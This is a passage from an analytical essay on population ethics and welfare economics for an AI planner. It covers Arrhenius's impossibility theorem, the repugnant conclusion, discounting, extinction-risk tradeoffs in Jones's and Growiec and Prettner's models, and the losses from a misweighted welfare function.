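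The total view has a milder form of this problem. With fixed resources, it implies that killing someone and creating a happier replacement is right if total welfare rises. In the comments on the forum post, defenders replied that killings spread fear and grief, so the total would rarely rise in practice. The post's author answered that anyone who wanted to maximise the total would try to reshape society so that such killings did less harm. A human government is unlikely to manage this, but an AI that could shape people's attitudes might. Another commenter proposed maximising average welfare but banning killing, which would protect existing people but would not stop the AI from preventing births.

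### An impossibility theorem

It would be natural to look for a fourth rule that avoids all these results. Arrhenius proved that no rule can meet five conditions that each seem hard to reject:

- Egalitarian dominance. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, the equal one is better.
- Non-extreme priority. A slight benefit to one person doesn't outweigh huge benefits to enough other people. For some number of people, raising them all from barely good lives to excellent ones is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off.
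- Non-elitism. It is no worse to move one person at the top down a small step if enough people lower down rise to the level where she ends up.
- Weak non-sadism. There is some number of people, at some level of suffering, whose addition would be no better than adding any number of people with good lives.
- Weak quality addition. Whatever population we start with, there is some group of excellent lives and some group of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

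The proof relies on repeating small steps. Arrhenius shows, for instance, that non-elitism allows much larger sacrifices than it seems to. Applied many times, it allows any number of people at the top to fall most of the way to the bottom, provided that enough people at the bottom rise slightly. Combined with the other conditions, such trades lead to a contradiction.

Each of the rules discussed so far fails at least one condition. The total view fails weak quality addition, since enough barely good lives can outweigh any amount of agony. The average view fails weak non-sadism, and so does the critical-level view if the critical level is above zero. A rule based only on the welfare of the worst-off person fails non-extreme priority.

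The theorem assumes that a finite number of small steps leads from any level of welfare to any other. Someone might deny this and hold that no number of mediocre lives can equal one excellent life. That avoids the problem at most partly, because later versions of the theorem, which deal with choices under risk, don't need the assumption.

Arrow's theorem assumes limited information about welfare, so planners could avoid it by comparing one person's gains with another's losses. Arrhenius's theorem holds even if we know everyone's exact welfare, so better measurement can't avoid it, and a designer has to decide which of the theorem's conditions to give up. The AI researcher Peter Eckersley took such theorems as a reason to keep an AI uncertain about its goals.

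### Must a good rule avoid the repugnant conclusion?

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a statement signed by 29 philosophers and economists. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They don't endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they disagree about the reasons for their shared claim.

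Some of the signatories doubt the intuition. People are bad at imagining billions of lives and at adding up many small goods. They may also picture themselves in the smaller, happier population, or imagine a life "barely worth living" as one that is actually bad. Late in his career, Parfit came to think he had been wrong to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusion was implausible.

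Spears and Budolfson argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that every candidate rule has some repugnant implication if we include cases in which new people join a population that the choice doesn't affect. For example, suppose 1,000 people lived in the past, each with a welfare of zero. Adding one person with a welfare of 10 raises the average over everyone who has ever lived to about 0.01, but adding 1,000 people with a welfare of 1 raises it to 0.5. So on the average view, adding many mediocre lives is better here than adding one excellent life.

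Zuber and his co-authors make a reasonable case that one unwelcome implication shouldn't rule out a theory. However, accepting the repugnant conclusion doesn't remove the impossibility. Arrhenius replaced the requirement to avoid it with weak quality addition, which is compatible with the repugnant conclusion. Anyone who also rejects weak quality addition has to accept that enough barely good lives can compensate for terrible ones.

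The statement also makes the practical argument that the enormous population in Parfit's example may never be possible. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears suggest in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that all views might recommend the same climate policy even though they disagree in theory. That seems plausible when a policy changes the population only slightly, but it is much less plausible for an AI that can choose the size of the population.

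### How many people would a maximiser choose?

To see what the AI would choose, assume that total consumption *C* is fixed and that everyone gets an equal share, so each of *N* people consumes $c = C/N$. Fixed total consumption is unrealistic today because more people produce more, but it is a more reasonable assumption in a fully automated economy, where output doesn't depend on people's work.

We can use the standard formula for *u*, measuring consumption so that a life is worth zero at *c* = 1. The planner on the total view maximises

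$$N\,u(C/N) = C\,\frac{u(c)}{c}$$

and since *C* is fixed, this means getting the most welfare per unit of consumption. The best level is

$$c^* = \theta^{1/(\theta-1)}$$

This is about 2.72 times the zero level for logarithmic utility, 2.25 times at *θ* = 1.5 and twice at *θ* = 2. Below that level, too much of each person's consumption goes to bringing her life up to zero welfare. Above it, the planner could create more welfare by dividing the same goods among more people.

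These levels of consumption are low, but the lives are more than barely worth living. At *θ* = 2, each person has half the maximum welfare that consumption could give her. The repugnant conclusion is a claim about how two populations compare, with no limit on the resources used, and doesn't predict what a planner would choose with a given stock of goods.

If utility is logarithmic, a billion people who each consume ten times the zero level have a total welfare of 2.3 billion. The same goods could support 3.7 billion people at the level that maximizes total welfare, for a total of 3.7 billion, or 9.9 billion people at 1.01 times the zero level, for a total of only about 0.1 billion. To exceed the original population's total welfare, a population at 1.01 times the zero level would need more than 231 billion people and about 23 times as many goods.

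*Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* makes the general point with a different rule, which multiplies average happiness by the logarithm of the population. This rule implies the repugnant conclusion but can still favour a small, very happy population when resources are limited. The next table shows which outcome each of several rules ranks best with the goods from the example above, again with logarithmic utility.

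| Rule | People | Consumption per person, in multiples of the zero level |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3.7 billion | 2.72 |
| Critical level at a welfare of 1 | 1.4 billion | 7.39 |
| Average times logarithm of population | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Average | 1 | 10 billion |

The AI would therefore choose a population of anywhere from one person to several billion, depending on the rule. If the billion people in the example already exist, an AI following the total view would cut their consumption by 73 per cent so that more people could exist.

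The result also depends on the zero level. In the earlier example, one person's choices about danger fitted a zero level of about $100 a year at *θ* = 1 and $5,700 at *θ* = 2. The best consumption per person is then about $270 a year at *θ* = 1, which is less than a dollar a day, and about $11,400 at *θ* = 2. Few people would trust a formula that gives $270 as the best level, and this is a good reason to doubt that the formula describes such low consumption correctly.

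If the planner can always adjust the population, doubling total consumption doubles both the best number of people and their total welfare, whatever the value of *θ*. Consumption per person stays the same as the economy grows. Total welfare can therefore grow without limit, even when *θ* is above 1 and each person's welfare has a ceiling.

### Population in Growiec and Prettner's formula

Growiec and Prettner say that their Benthamite rule leads to the repugnant conclusion, in which as many people as possible live lives barely worth living. Their formula, $N\,u(C)$, doesn't support this. Because *C* is total consumption, adding people raises *N* and leaves *u* unchanged. The AI would always rate a larger population higher, even if each person fell far below the zero level. With the goods in the example, it would rate 100 billion people a hundred times as highly as a billion, although each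 would have only a tenth of what Growiec and Prettner interpret as subsistence.

Their Millian formula, $u(C)$, leaves out the number of people, so an AI that maximised it would have no reason to keep the population low for a given total consumption. Their remarks about population make more sense if consumption per person, $C/N$, replaces *C*. Even then, with total consumption fixed, an AI following the Benthamite rule would stop adding people when consumption per person fell to two to three times the zero level, for the values of *θ* considered here.

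The general formula has a further problem. If everyone has an equal share of a fixed total, the expression inside *u* becomes

$$C\,N^{(1-\mu)/\mu}$$

so *μ*, which is meant to control only aversion to inequality, affects the choice of population even when everyone is equal. At *μ* = 0.5, doubling the population doubles this expression, although each person's consumption halves. An AI with *ν* = 0, which is supposed to be indifferent to numbers, would still want as many people as possible. At *μ* = −1, doubling the population cuts the expression to a quarter.

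Dividing the sum inside the brackets by *N* solves this and also corrects the measure of inequality. With equal shares, the expression then equals $C/N$ for every *μ*. Setting *ν* to 1 gives the total view, setting it to 0 gives the average view, and values in between give extra people partial weight. At *ν* = 0.5 with logarithmic utility, the best consumption per person is 7.39 times the zero level. The encyclopedia article *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) lists reducing the value of additional people as one of several ways to avoid the repugnant conclusion, but warns that such theories often have other counterintuitive results.

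Growiec and Prettner leave the population *N* out of their simulations and adjust the discount rate instead. If the population grows at a constant rate *n*, then $N^\nu$ grows at rate *νn*, which offsets part of the discounting. They account for this by replacing *ρ* with *ρ* − *νn*. For example, when *ρ* is 4 per cent, *n* is 1 per cent and *ν* = 1, the planner discounts a typical person's welfare at 3 per cent. This describes the total view only if the growth rate in the simulation is also that of consumption per person.

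The shortcut works if the planner's choices don't affect population growth, as Growiec and Prettner specify. It fails if the AI changes the growth rate *n*, because different plans then need different discount rates. A planner who maximised total welfare and could create people freely would let the population grow as fast as total consumption, which might grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. The highest discount rate in the simulations is only 5 per cent, so later years would count for more than earlier ones, and total welfare would be infinite if humanity never died out. Ordinary human births couldn't produce such growth, but Growiec and Prettner expect the AI to control population growth, so the assumption that it stays fixed is doubtful.

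### Who counts?

All these formulas need a list of the individuals whose welfare goes into them. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a place on such a list "standing". His subject is AI systems that combine people's ethical views, but he notes that an AI with a goal fixed in advance raises similar questions. If a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its passengers, the people who breathe its pollution have no standing.

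Baum argues that designers can't leave the choice of who counts to the AI. If it asks people who should count, someone must first decide whom it asks. Democracies faced the same problem when they extended the vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Giving standing only to adults would leave out many living people, since about a quarter of humanity is under 15.

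If an AI considers only what people alive today want, later generations count only as far as today's people care about them. Baum thinks this could be an extreme injustice, because Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years and future people could vastly outnumber us. But it is hard to give future people full standing when the AI also decides which of them will exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create a happy person harms nobody. This fits the common belief that couples have no duty to have children just because the children would be happy. But applied strictly, the view also gives the AI no reason to avoid creating someone who will suffer, unless we treat bad lives differently from good ones.

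Growiec and Prettner's formula counts only human consumption, so animals and forests matter in it only if people use or enjoy them. Including animals' welfare directly would require comparing welfare across species and setting a zero level for each, and it could change who gets resources. If a mouse needs a thousandth of a person's consumption and has a hundredth of a person's welfare, the same resources produce ten times as much welfare in mice as in people. An AI that maximized total welfare would then replace people with mice, unless its designers had given people priority for some other reason.

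AI systems raise the same question about what we are building. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose a welfare function with a parameter for it:

$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,\bigl[\,U(C_Y) + \lambda\,V(X_A)\,\bigr]\,dt$$

Here *r* is the discount rate, $C_Y$ is human consumption, and $X_A$ is the work of AI agents that nobody checks and that departs from what people intended. This work uses resources that people could otherwise consume or invest. *U* and *V* convert $C_Y$ and $X_A$ into welfare, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the welfare from $X_A$ counts. At *λ* = 0, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Parasite View", what the agents use up is a loss. At *λ* = 1, the "Successor View", the agents are humanity's descendants and their consumption is as valid as ours. Human consumption could then fall to zero without reducing welfare, if the AI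 civilisation did well enough.

The parameter makes a hidden moral assumption explicit, but $X_A$ is an odd measure of what AI systems consume. One of Catalini and colleagues' examples is software that passes its tests but contains a dangerous flaw. At *λ* = 1, the effort spent producing that software could count as a successor's welfare. If the agents did exactly what people wanted, $X_A$ would be zero, so an obedient AI that suffered would count for nothing at any value of *λ*. The function also leaves open whether AI systems have any welfare. If they have no experiences and nothing can be good or bad for them, *V* should be zero however high *λ* is. If they do have welfare, a designer has to decide whether a million identical copies count a million times as much as one.

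If copies count separately, even a small weight *λ* on AI welfare can direct most resources to AI systems. In an invented example, a fixed number of people have welfare equal to the logarithm of their total consumption, while each unit of resources given to AI systems adds one unit of welfare because it is used to run more copies. To maximise the weighted sum, a planner gives people 1/*λ* units and the AI systems everything else. At *λ* = 0.01, people get all of an economy of 100 units. If the economy grows a thousandfold, they still get 100 units, and the AI systems get the other 99,900.

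## How do time and extinction risk enter, and how much do they change the answer?

A designer who has settled whose welfare counts still has to compare welfare at different dates and decide what chance of losing all later welfare to accept. In the planning problem, the discount rate *ρ* weights welfare by date, and the survival probability *M(t)* accounts for extinction risk. Economists have used similar formulas to ask how much extinction risk a planner should accept for the growth that transformative AI might bring. Their answers range from more than 90 per cent to about one in 90,000, depending mostly on assumptions about welfare.

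### Valuing later welfare less

Growiec and Prettner try discount rates from 0.2 to 5 per cent a year. Welfare a century from now counts for 82 per cent as much as welfare today at the lowest rate, and 0.7 per cent as much at the highest.

These rates apply to welfare, not to money. If people grow richer, a later dollar adds less welfare even when *ρ* is zero. Its value falls by roughly *ρ* + *θg* a year, where *g* is the growth rate of consumption. With *ρ* = 0, *θ* = 1.5 and *g* = 1.75 per cent, that is about 2.6 per cent a year. A planner can therefore treat all generations equally and still favour spending on people today, because they are poorer.

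The main argument against a positive *ρ* is that a person's date of birth doesn't seem to affect how much her welfare matters. Frank Ramsey, whose 1928 paper on saving led to the planning problem, called such discounting ethically indefensible. At 3 per cent a year, one life today outweighs 400 equally good lives two hundred years from now.

Some people reply that we owe more to those close to us, such as our children, than to distant descendants. That may justify a parent's choices, but it gives a planner no reason to favour a stranger alive today over one born later.

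A better argument for discounting is that equal treatment can require enormous sacrifices from the earliest generations. In a fully automated economy, where output is proportional to capital, a planner using the standard formula saves a share (*r* − *ρ*)/(*θr*) of net output, where *r* is the net return on capital. If *r* is 30 per cent and utility is logarithmic (*θ* = 1), the planner saves 90 per cent at *ρ* = 3 per cent and 99.3 per cent at *ρ* = 0.2 per cent. As *ρ* approaches zero, people consume almost nothing because saving for later always looks better. Choosing a higher curvature *θ* also avoids this result, since with *θ* = 2 the planner never saves more than half.

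Without discounting, an endless future of good lives has infinite total welfare whether the economy grows by 2 per cent a year or 30, so the formula can't rank the two futures.

People's behaviour doesn't settle what *ρ* should be. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a synthesis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33 per cent a year on average, with wide variation between settings. Models of whole economies typically use about 5 per cent. Even if the two figures agreed, they would describe how impatient people are about their own lives, not how much they think later people matter.

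The least controversial reason for discounting is that humanity may not survive to enjoy later welfare. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government used a rate of 0.1 per cent a year for this reason alone. But the planning problem already includes the chance of extinction in *M(t)*. If designers estimated *ρ* from the behaviour of people who fear death or extinction and then multiplied by *M(t)*, the AI would count some of the risk twice.

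### How much risk is faster growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares the gains from AI with the chance that it kills everyone. In the simpler of its two models, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. A planner decides how many years to use it, and people then consume the resulting amount for ever.

The trade-off depends on the worth of a year of life, measured in years' consumption:

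$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

Here $u'(c)$ is the welfare that one more unit of consumption adds. Using the AI for another year adds growth $g$ but carries a probability $\delta$ of extinction, so the planner continues until $v(c) = g/\delta$, which is 10 in this case. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and estimates consumption per person at about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6 today.

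With logarithmic utility, *v* rises by only 1 each time consumption grows 2.7-fold. For *v* to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10 per cent. Over those 40 years the risk of extinction adds up to 33 per cent, which the planner accepts in return for a two-in-three chance of the 55-fold rise in consumption.

At *θ* = 2, the value of a year of life rises much faster as people get richer. The planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the accumulated extinction risk is 4 per cent. At *θ* = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, when the risk is 2 per cent.

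The one-in-three figure, however, depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never uses the AI, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says that both yearly risks are "completely made up", and Stanford GSB Insights (2024) reports his warning that the results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

In Jones's second model, extinction happens either as soon as people start using the AI or never, so there is no yearly risk to guess. The planner compares expected welfare with the AI to welfare without it. In the no-AI case, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

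| What the AI brings if humanity survives | θ = 1.01 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10 per cent a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10 per cent, and half as many deaths each year | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds little at *θ* = 2 because welfare has a ceiling and 10 per cent growth already brings people close to it. At *θ* = 1 or below, welfare has no ceiling, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer values of *θ* above 1.

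### Why Growiec and Prettner's limits are so much lower

Growiec and Prettner ask almost the same question, assuming growth of 1.75 per cent without an AI takeover. If the AI raises growth to 30 per cent and the discount rate is 3 per cent, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 per cent at *θ* = 1, 0.28 per cent at *θ* = 1.5 and 0.00115 per cent at *θ* = 2. One sentence in their paper gives the figure for *θ* = 1.5 as 0.0028 per cent, but their table and discussion of the results both give 0.28 per cent, and recalculating confirms it.

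At *θ* = 2, their limit is about 4,000 times lower than Jones's, although they assume AI brings three times as much growth. Most of the difference comes from the zero level, the consumption at which a life is worth nothing.

Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, so welfare is zero at a consumption of 1. They start from today's consumption but don't state its value. A starting value of 47,000 reproduces all three of their limits to the digits given above. If that is one person's yearly consumption in dollars, the formula implies that a life is worth living on anything over one dollar a year.

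Setting the zero level so low makes survival extremely valuable compared with extra consumption. At *θ* = 2, utility is 1 − 1/*c* and *v* equals *c* − 1, so a year of life is worth about 47,000 years' consumption, or $2.2 billion. Someone with this utility function would give up about $15,000 of her $47,000 annual consumption to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of losing that year of life. If *v* were 6, she would give up about $2.80.

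Neither paper tests what happens when only the zero level changes, but the calculation is short. The highest acceptable risk is

$$p = 1 - \frac{W_0}{W_{AI}}$$

where $W_0$ is total discounted welfare without the AI and $W_{AI}$ is the total with it, if humanity survives. At *θ* = 2, each total has the form

$$W = \frac{1}{\rho} - \frac{1}{x\,(\rho + g)}$$

where *x* is starting consumption as a multiple of the zero level. With *x* = 47,000, the totals are 33.33289 without the AI and 33.33327 with it. They are nearly equal because people start so close to the ceiling, and *p* is 0.00115 per cent.

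Setting *x* to 7 makes a year of life worth 6 years' consumption, as in Jones's paper. The totals become 30.33 and 32.90, and *p* rises to 7.8 per cent. The next table shows the same change at all three curvatures, with the growth and discount rates as before.

| | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner's highest acceptable risk | 45% | 0.28% | 0.00115% |
| Worth of a year of life in their formula, in years' consumption | 11 | 430 | 47,000 |
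| Zero level at which a year is worth 6, if people start at $47,000 | $117 | $2,938 | $6,714 |
| Highest acceptable risk if a year is worth 6 | 59% | 16% | 8% |

In Growiec and Prettner's results, raising *θ* from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of almost 40,000. When a year of life is given the same value in each column, the factor is less than 8. So most of the apparent effect of curvature in their paper comes from an extremely low zero level, which matters more at higher curvatures.

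Differences in growth and discounting can't explain the gap between the papers. If we use Jones's rates at *θ* = 2 and keep a zero level of $1, the acceptable risk falls further, to about 0.0007 per cent.

The figure of 6 is uncertain too. It comes from what Americans pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying, and people may feel differently about a risk to everyone. But moderate errors in the figure matter much less than the choice of a one-dollar zero level. At *θ* = 2, the acceptable risk is about 14 per cent if a year of life is worth 3 years' consumption and about 4 per cent if it is worth 12.

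Growiec and Prettner conclude that with a realistic curvature, a planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. The recalculated limits support this less strongly. The paper reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run leading AI companies, have mentioned a p(doom) of about 10 to 25 per cent. A planner with *θ* = 2 should still refuse a risk of that size. At *θ* = 1.5, the limit of 16 per cent falls within that range, so the decision would depend on which estimate was right.

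### Paying to make AI safer

The case for spending on safety depends less on these assumptions. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption a planner would give up to remove the risk, assuming the AI arrives anyway. With logarithmic utility and the same growth and discount rates, the planner would give up as much as 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction.

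Giving up seven-eighths of consumption would set people back only about seven years, because consumption in this scenario doubles every 2.3 years. Most of the payment would come out of wealth that doesn't exist yet, so the figure is a poor guide to what people could afford to spend on safety before such growth begins.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from what people already pay to avoid danger. By that measure, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If that risk is spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones tried, a planner should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. The result is therefore useful to people who reject longtermist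 arguments or can't agree on a discount rate.

### Patience can favour either side

A planner who cares more about the future will take fewer risks with it only if welfare has a ceiling. The limits below use the same growth rates as before and value a year of life at 6 years' consumption.

| Discount rate | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 per cent | 91% | 1.4% |
| 1 per cent | 78% | 4.8% |
| 5 per cent | 47% | 8.7% |

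At *θ* = 2, utility has a ceiling, and AI mostly brings people to it sooner. Ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year closes 97 per cent of the gap between current utility and the ceiling in 200 years, and growth of 30 per cent does so in 12. A patient planner can wait for ordinary growth, and has a long future to lose to extinction. With logarithmic utility, the difference between the two growth paths keeps widening, and a patient planner gives those distant gains more weight. Agreeing to discount the future less would therefore make a dispute about curvature worse.

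When *θ* is below 1, fast growth and a low discount rate can outweigh every other consideration. At *θ* = 0.7, one of the values that Growiec and Prettner test and close to Chetty's estimate from labour supply, welfare eventually grows by 9 per cent a year if consumption grows by 30 per cent. That outpaces a discount rate of 3 per cent, so total welfare with the AI is infinite and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. I wouldn't treat this as a reason to take the gamble, because the result holds only if consumption keeps growing by 30 per cent a year for ever on a finite planet and people keep benefiting from it.

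Discounting also makes a planner mind later extinction less. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, with *θ* = 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner would build an AI that is certain to kill everyone, as long as this happens at least 196 years after the takeover. At 3 per cent a year, everything after year 196 makes up only 0.28 per cent of total discounted welfare, so the planner treats losing it for certain like a 0.28 per cent chance of immediate extinction. If a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption, the minimum delay falls to 63 years.

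With a 3 per cent discount rate, going ahead is the better choice under the formula, even though children alive at the takeover could live to see extinction. Many people would see that as a reason to reject the rate, at least for decisions about extinction.

### Longer lives

AI might also help people live longer. In Jones's model, cutting the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent raises the acceptable risk at *θ* = 2 from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra consumption loses value as people approach the ceiling, but an extra year of life adds a whole year's welfare. If the planner also discounts the future very little, and AI brings infinite consumption as well as longer lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent even at *θ* = 3.

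These results depend on how the planner counts people. Jones's planner adds up everyone's welfare, and the population grows faster when fewer people die and the birth rate stays the same. Jones also gives an example without growth, in which the same number of people are born each year but live for 200 years instead of 100. The population doubles, so total welfare does too, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a 50 per cent risk of extinction to achieve this.

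Under Growiec and Prettner's Millian rule, the same change has no value, because the average person alive is no better off at any moment. A planner using this rule would accept no risk to achieve it. Averaging over whole lives would count the change as a gain, since each person gets twice as much life. So a designer who wants an AI to value longer lives sensibly has to settle a question from population ethics first.

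### Does more danger make people care less about the future?

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner separate two reasons to be impatient. A person may die, and humanity may die out. For someone who cares only about herself, the two are equally bad. If her yearly risk of dying is *m* and the yearly risk of extinction is *M*, she multiplies the value of next year's welfare by

$$(1-M)(1-m)$$

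Someone who cares about her descendants as much as herself has a kind of insurance against her own death, because they can enjoy what she leaves behind. If births in her family replace deaths, the factor is just 1 − *M*. Her descendants can't insure her against extinction, because it would kill them too.

Suppose *m* is 1 per cent and *M* rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Both people become more impatient. The selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.1 to 2 per cent, while the rate of the person who cares about her family rises tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

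Growiec and Prettner conclude that when people learn extinction is more likely, they discount the future more and so have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner make one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk.

That exception seems to cover most of what we would call prevention. Suppose welfare stays constant at 1 a year, and a planner discounts at 3 per cent a year for reasons other than extinction risk. The future is then worth 1/(0.03 + *M*), where *M* is the yearly risk of extinction. Removing that risk for good raises the value of the future from 25 to 33 if the risk is 1 per cent, and from 12.5 to 33 if it is 5 per cent, so a complete solution adds more value when the world is more dangerous.

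The paradox does hold for partial measures. Cutting the yearly risk by a tenth of a percentage point adds 0.64 to the value of the future when the risk starts at 1 per cent, but only 0.16 when it starts at 5 per cent, because humanity will probably go extinct from another cause anyway. The paradox also holds for investments that don't affect extinction, such as planting forests that take a century to mature. So people who think extinction is likely may reasonably lose interest in small improvements while supporting expensive attempts to end the danger.

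Growiec and Prettner stress that people act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. They think governments currently behave as if *M* were about zero. If so, the impatience in their model can't be the main reason governments do so little about extinction now, although it could become an obstacle once governments take the risk seriously.

### Whose attitude to risk and time should count?

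A planner who chooses for everyone needs one attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest that in practice a few leaders of AI companies may decide whether to take the gamble. Their success in business suggests that these leaders are less cautious than most people, and competition may push them to go ahead despite doubts. Growiec and Prettner say a *θ* of 1 or below could represent this situation.

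If a company's founder would happily accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, that might help us predict what will happen. But it doesn't tell us what a benevolent planner should do, because the other eight billion people would bear nearly all of the loss.

A planner may also have reason to be more cautious about extinction than people are about their own deaths. Growiec and Prettner cite Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argue that natural selection should favour more aversion to risks that strike everyone together than to equally large risks that strike people separately. Jones points out that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction would be worse, because it would also prevent any later generations and end everything people have built. Anyone who agrees should accept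 less risk than Jones's tables allow.

Willingness to accept extinction risk for growth should also vary with income. In Jones's first model at *θ* = 2, a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption to an average American, but 2.5 to someone with half the average consumption and 13 to someone with twice as much. If the AI raised everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, the richer person would never want to use it. The poorer person would want to use it for more than 11 years, at a total risk of about 11 per cent. This assumes that the poorer person would receive a proportional share of the gains.

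Adding up different people's welfare can give a result closer to one person's attitude than to another's. Suppose Ana has *θ* = 1 and Ben has *θ* = 2, both consume the same amount today, and each values a year of life at 6 years' consumption. With growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, Ana would accept a risk of up to 59 per cent and Ben up to 8 per cent. If a planner counts an extra dollar today equally for both and adds their expected welfare, the limit is 43 per cent. It is closer to Ana's limit because her possible gains are large enough to outweigh most of Ben's objection.

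People's discount rates are hard to combine for a different reason. Suppose Ana discounts at 1 per cent, Ben discounts at 5 per cent, and a planner averages the weights the two give to each later year. The planner's discount rate starts at 3 per cent, but falls to 1.5 per cent after 50 years and nearly 1 per cent after 100, because by then Ben's weights are close to zero.

This can make the planner reverse a decision without learning anything new. Suppose an investment reduces welfare by one unit in year 100 and raises it by 1.5 units in year 120. Today, the planner requires an increase of at least 1.23 units, so the investment looks worthwhile. If the planner averages again in year 100, with two people who have the same attitudes as Ana and Ben, it requires at least 1.69 units and cancels the plan.

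Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that this problem is general. If people discount the future at different rates, a planner who applies the same rule at each date can't always stick to earlier plans, unless the rule sometimes ignores unanimous preferences or follows one person's preferences. Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke found in 2018 that a planner can use one constant discount rate if the planner only has to respect preferences shared by everyone in every generation. But over a long enough period, that rate generally has to be lower than the most patient person's rate.

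A planner could also stay consistent by keeping today's averaged weights forever. An AI with a fixed goal would do this automatically. It would make the investment in year 100 even if the people alive then had the same mix of attitudes as people today and their averaged views favored keeping the money.

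## How much harm would an AI do by maximising a slightly wrong welfare function?

A designer who has to pick one value for every uncertain part of the formula will almost certainly get some of them wrong. The harm is often small if the AI's goal includes everything that matters but gives some of it the wrong weight. If the goal leaves out something that matters, the result can be the loss of everything we value.

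### Wrong weights and missing goods

Suppose welfare depends on two goods, food (*x*) and medicine (*y*), and the true formula is

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln x + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln y$$

An AI has one unit of resources to divide between the two goods, so *x* + *y* = 1, and the best choice is to spend half on each. Because the welfare function uses logarithms, each good's share of the resources equals its weight. An AI that weights food at 0.6 and medicine at 0.4 therefore spends 0.6 on food and 0.4 on medicine.

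We can measure the harm by finding the smaller total that, correctly divided, would be just as good for people. With a weight of 0.6, that total is 0.98, so the error is equivalent to losing 2 per cent of consumption. The loss rises to 40 per cent with a weight of 0.9 and 94 per cent with a weight of 0.999. With a weight of 1, the AI buys no medicine at all, and the loss of welfare has no limit because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

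The loss starts small because, near the best division, a little extra food is worth almost as much as the medicine it replaces. The next table repeats the calculation for other curvatures, assuming that the AI knows the curvature and gets only the weight wrong.

| Weight the AI puts on food | Loss at θ = 0 | Loss at θ = 0.5 | Loss at θ = 1 | Loss at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | 4% | 2% | 1% |
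| 0.9 | none | 39% | 40% | 25% |
| 1 (medicine left out) | none | 50% | everything | everything |

At *θ* = 0 welfare is linear and food can fully replace medicine, so even leaving medicine out does no harm. At *θ* = 2 a wrong weight does less harm than at *θ* = 1, because the AI's goal treats running short of either good as very bad. But this doesn't protect a good that the goal leaves out.

When the welfare function is linear, a tiny error in the weights can completely change what the AI buys. If the true weights are 0.501 on food and 0.499 on medicine, and the AI has them the wrong way round, it spends everything on medicine instead of food. Welfare falls by only 0.4 per cent, though, because the two goods are almost equally valuable. The greater danger is that the AI uses a linear function when the true one is curved. If the true function is logarithmic, an AI that uses a linear one with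 the same weights buys only food, which is as bad as leaving medicine out of the function. So a designer who doesn't know the form of the welfare function can't tell how accurate the weights have to be.

There is a general limit on the damage. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) includes a proof about an AI whose utility function is never wrong by more than some amount *ε*. In a single choice, such an AI loses at most 2*ε*, since it can overrate the option it picks by *ε* and underrate the best option by *ε*. If it chooses repeatedly, and each period counts *γ* times as much as the one before, the most it can lose is

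$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

If welfare runs from 0 to 100 in each period and the formula is never off by more than 1, the total loss from maximising it is no greater than if every period scored 2 points less than under the best possible plan.

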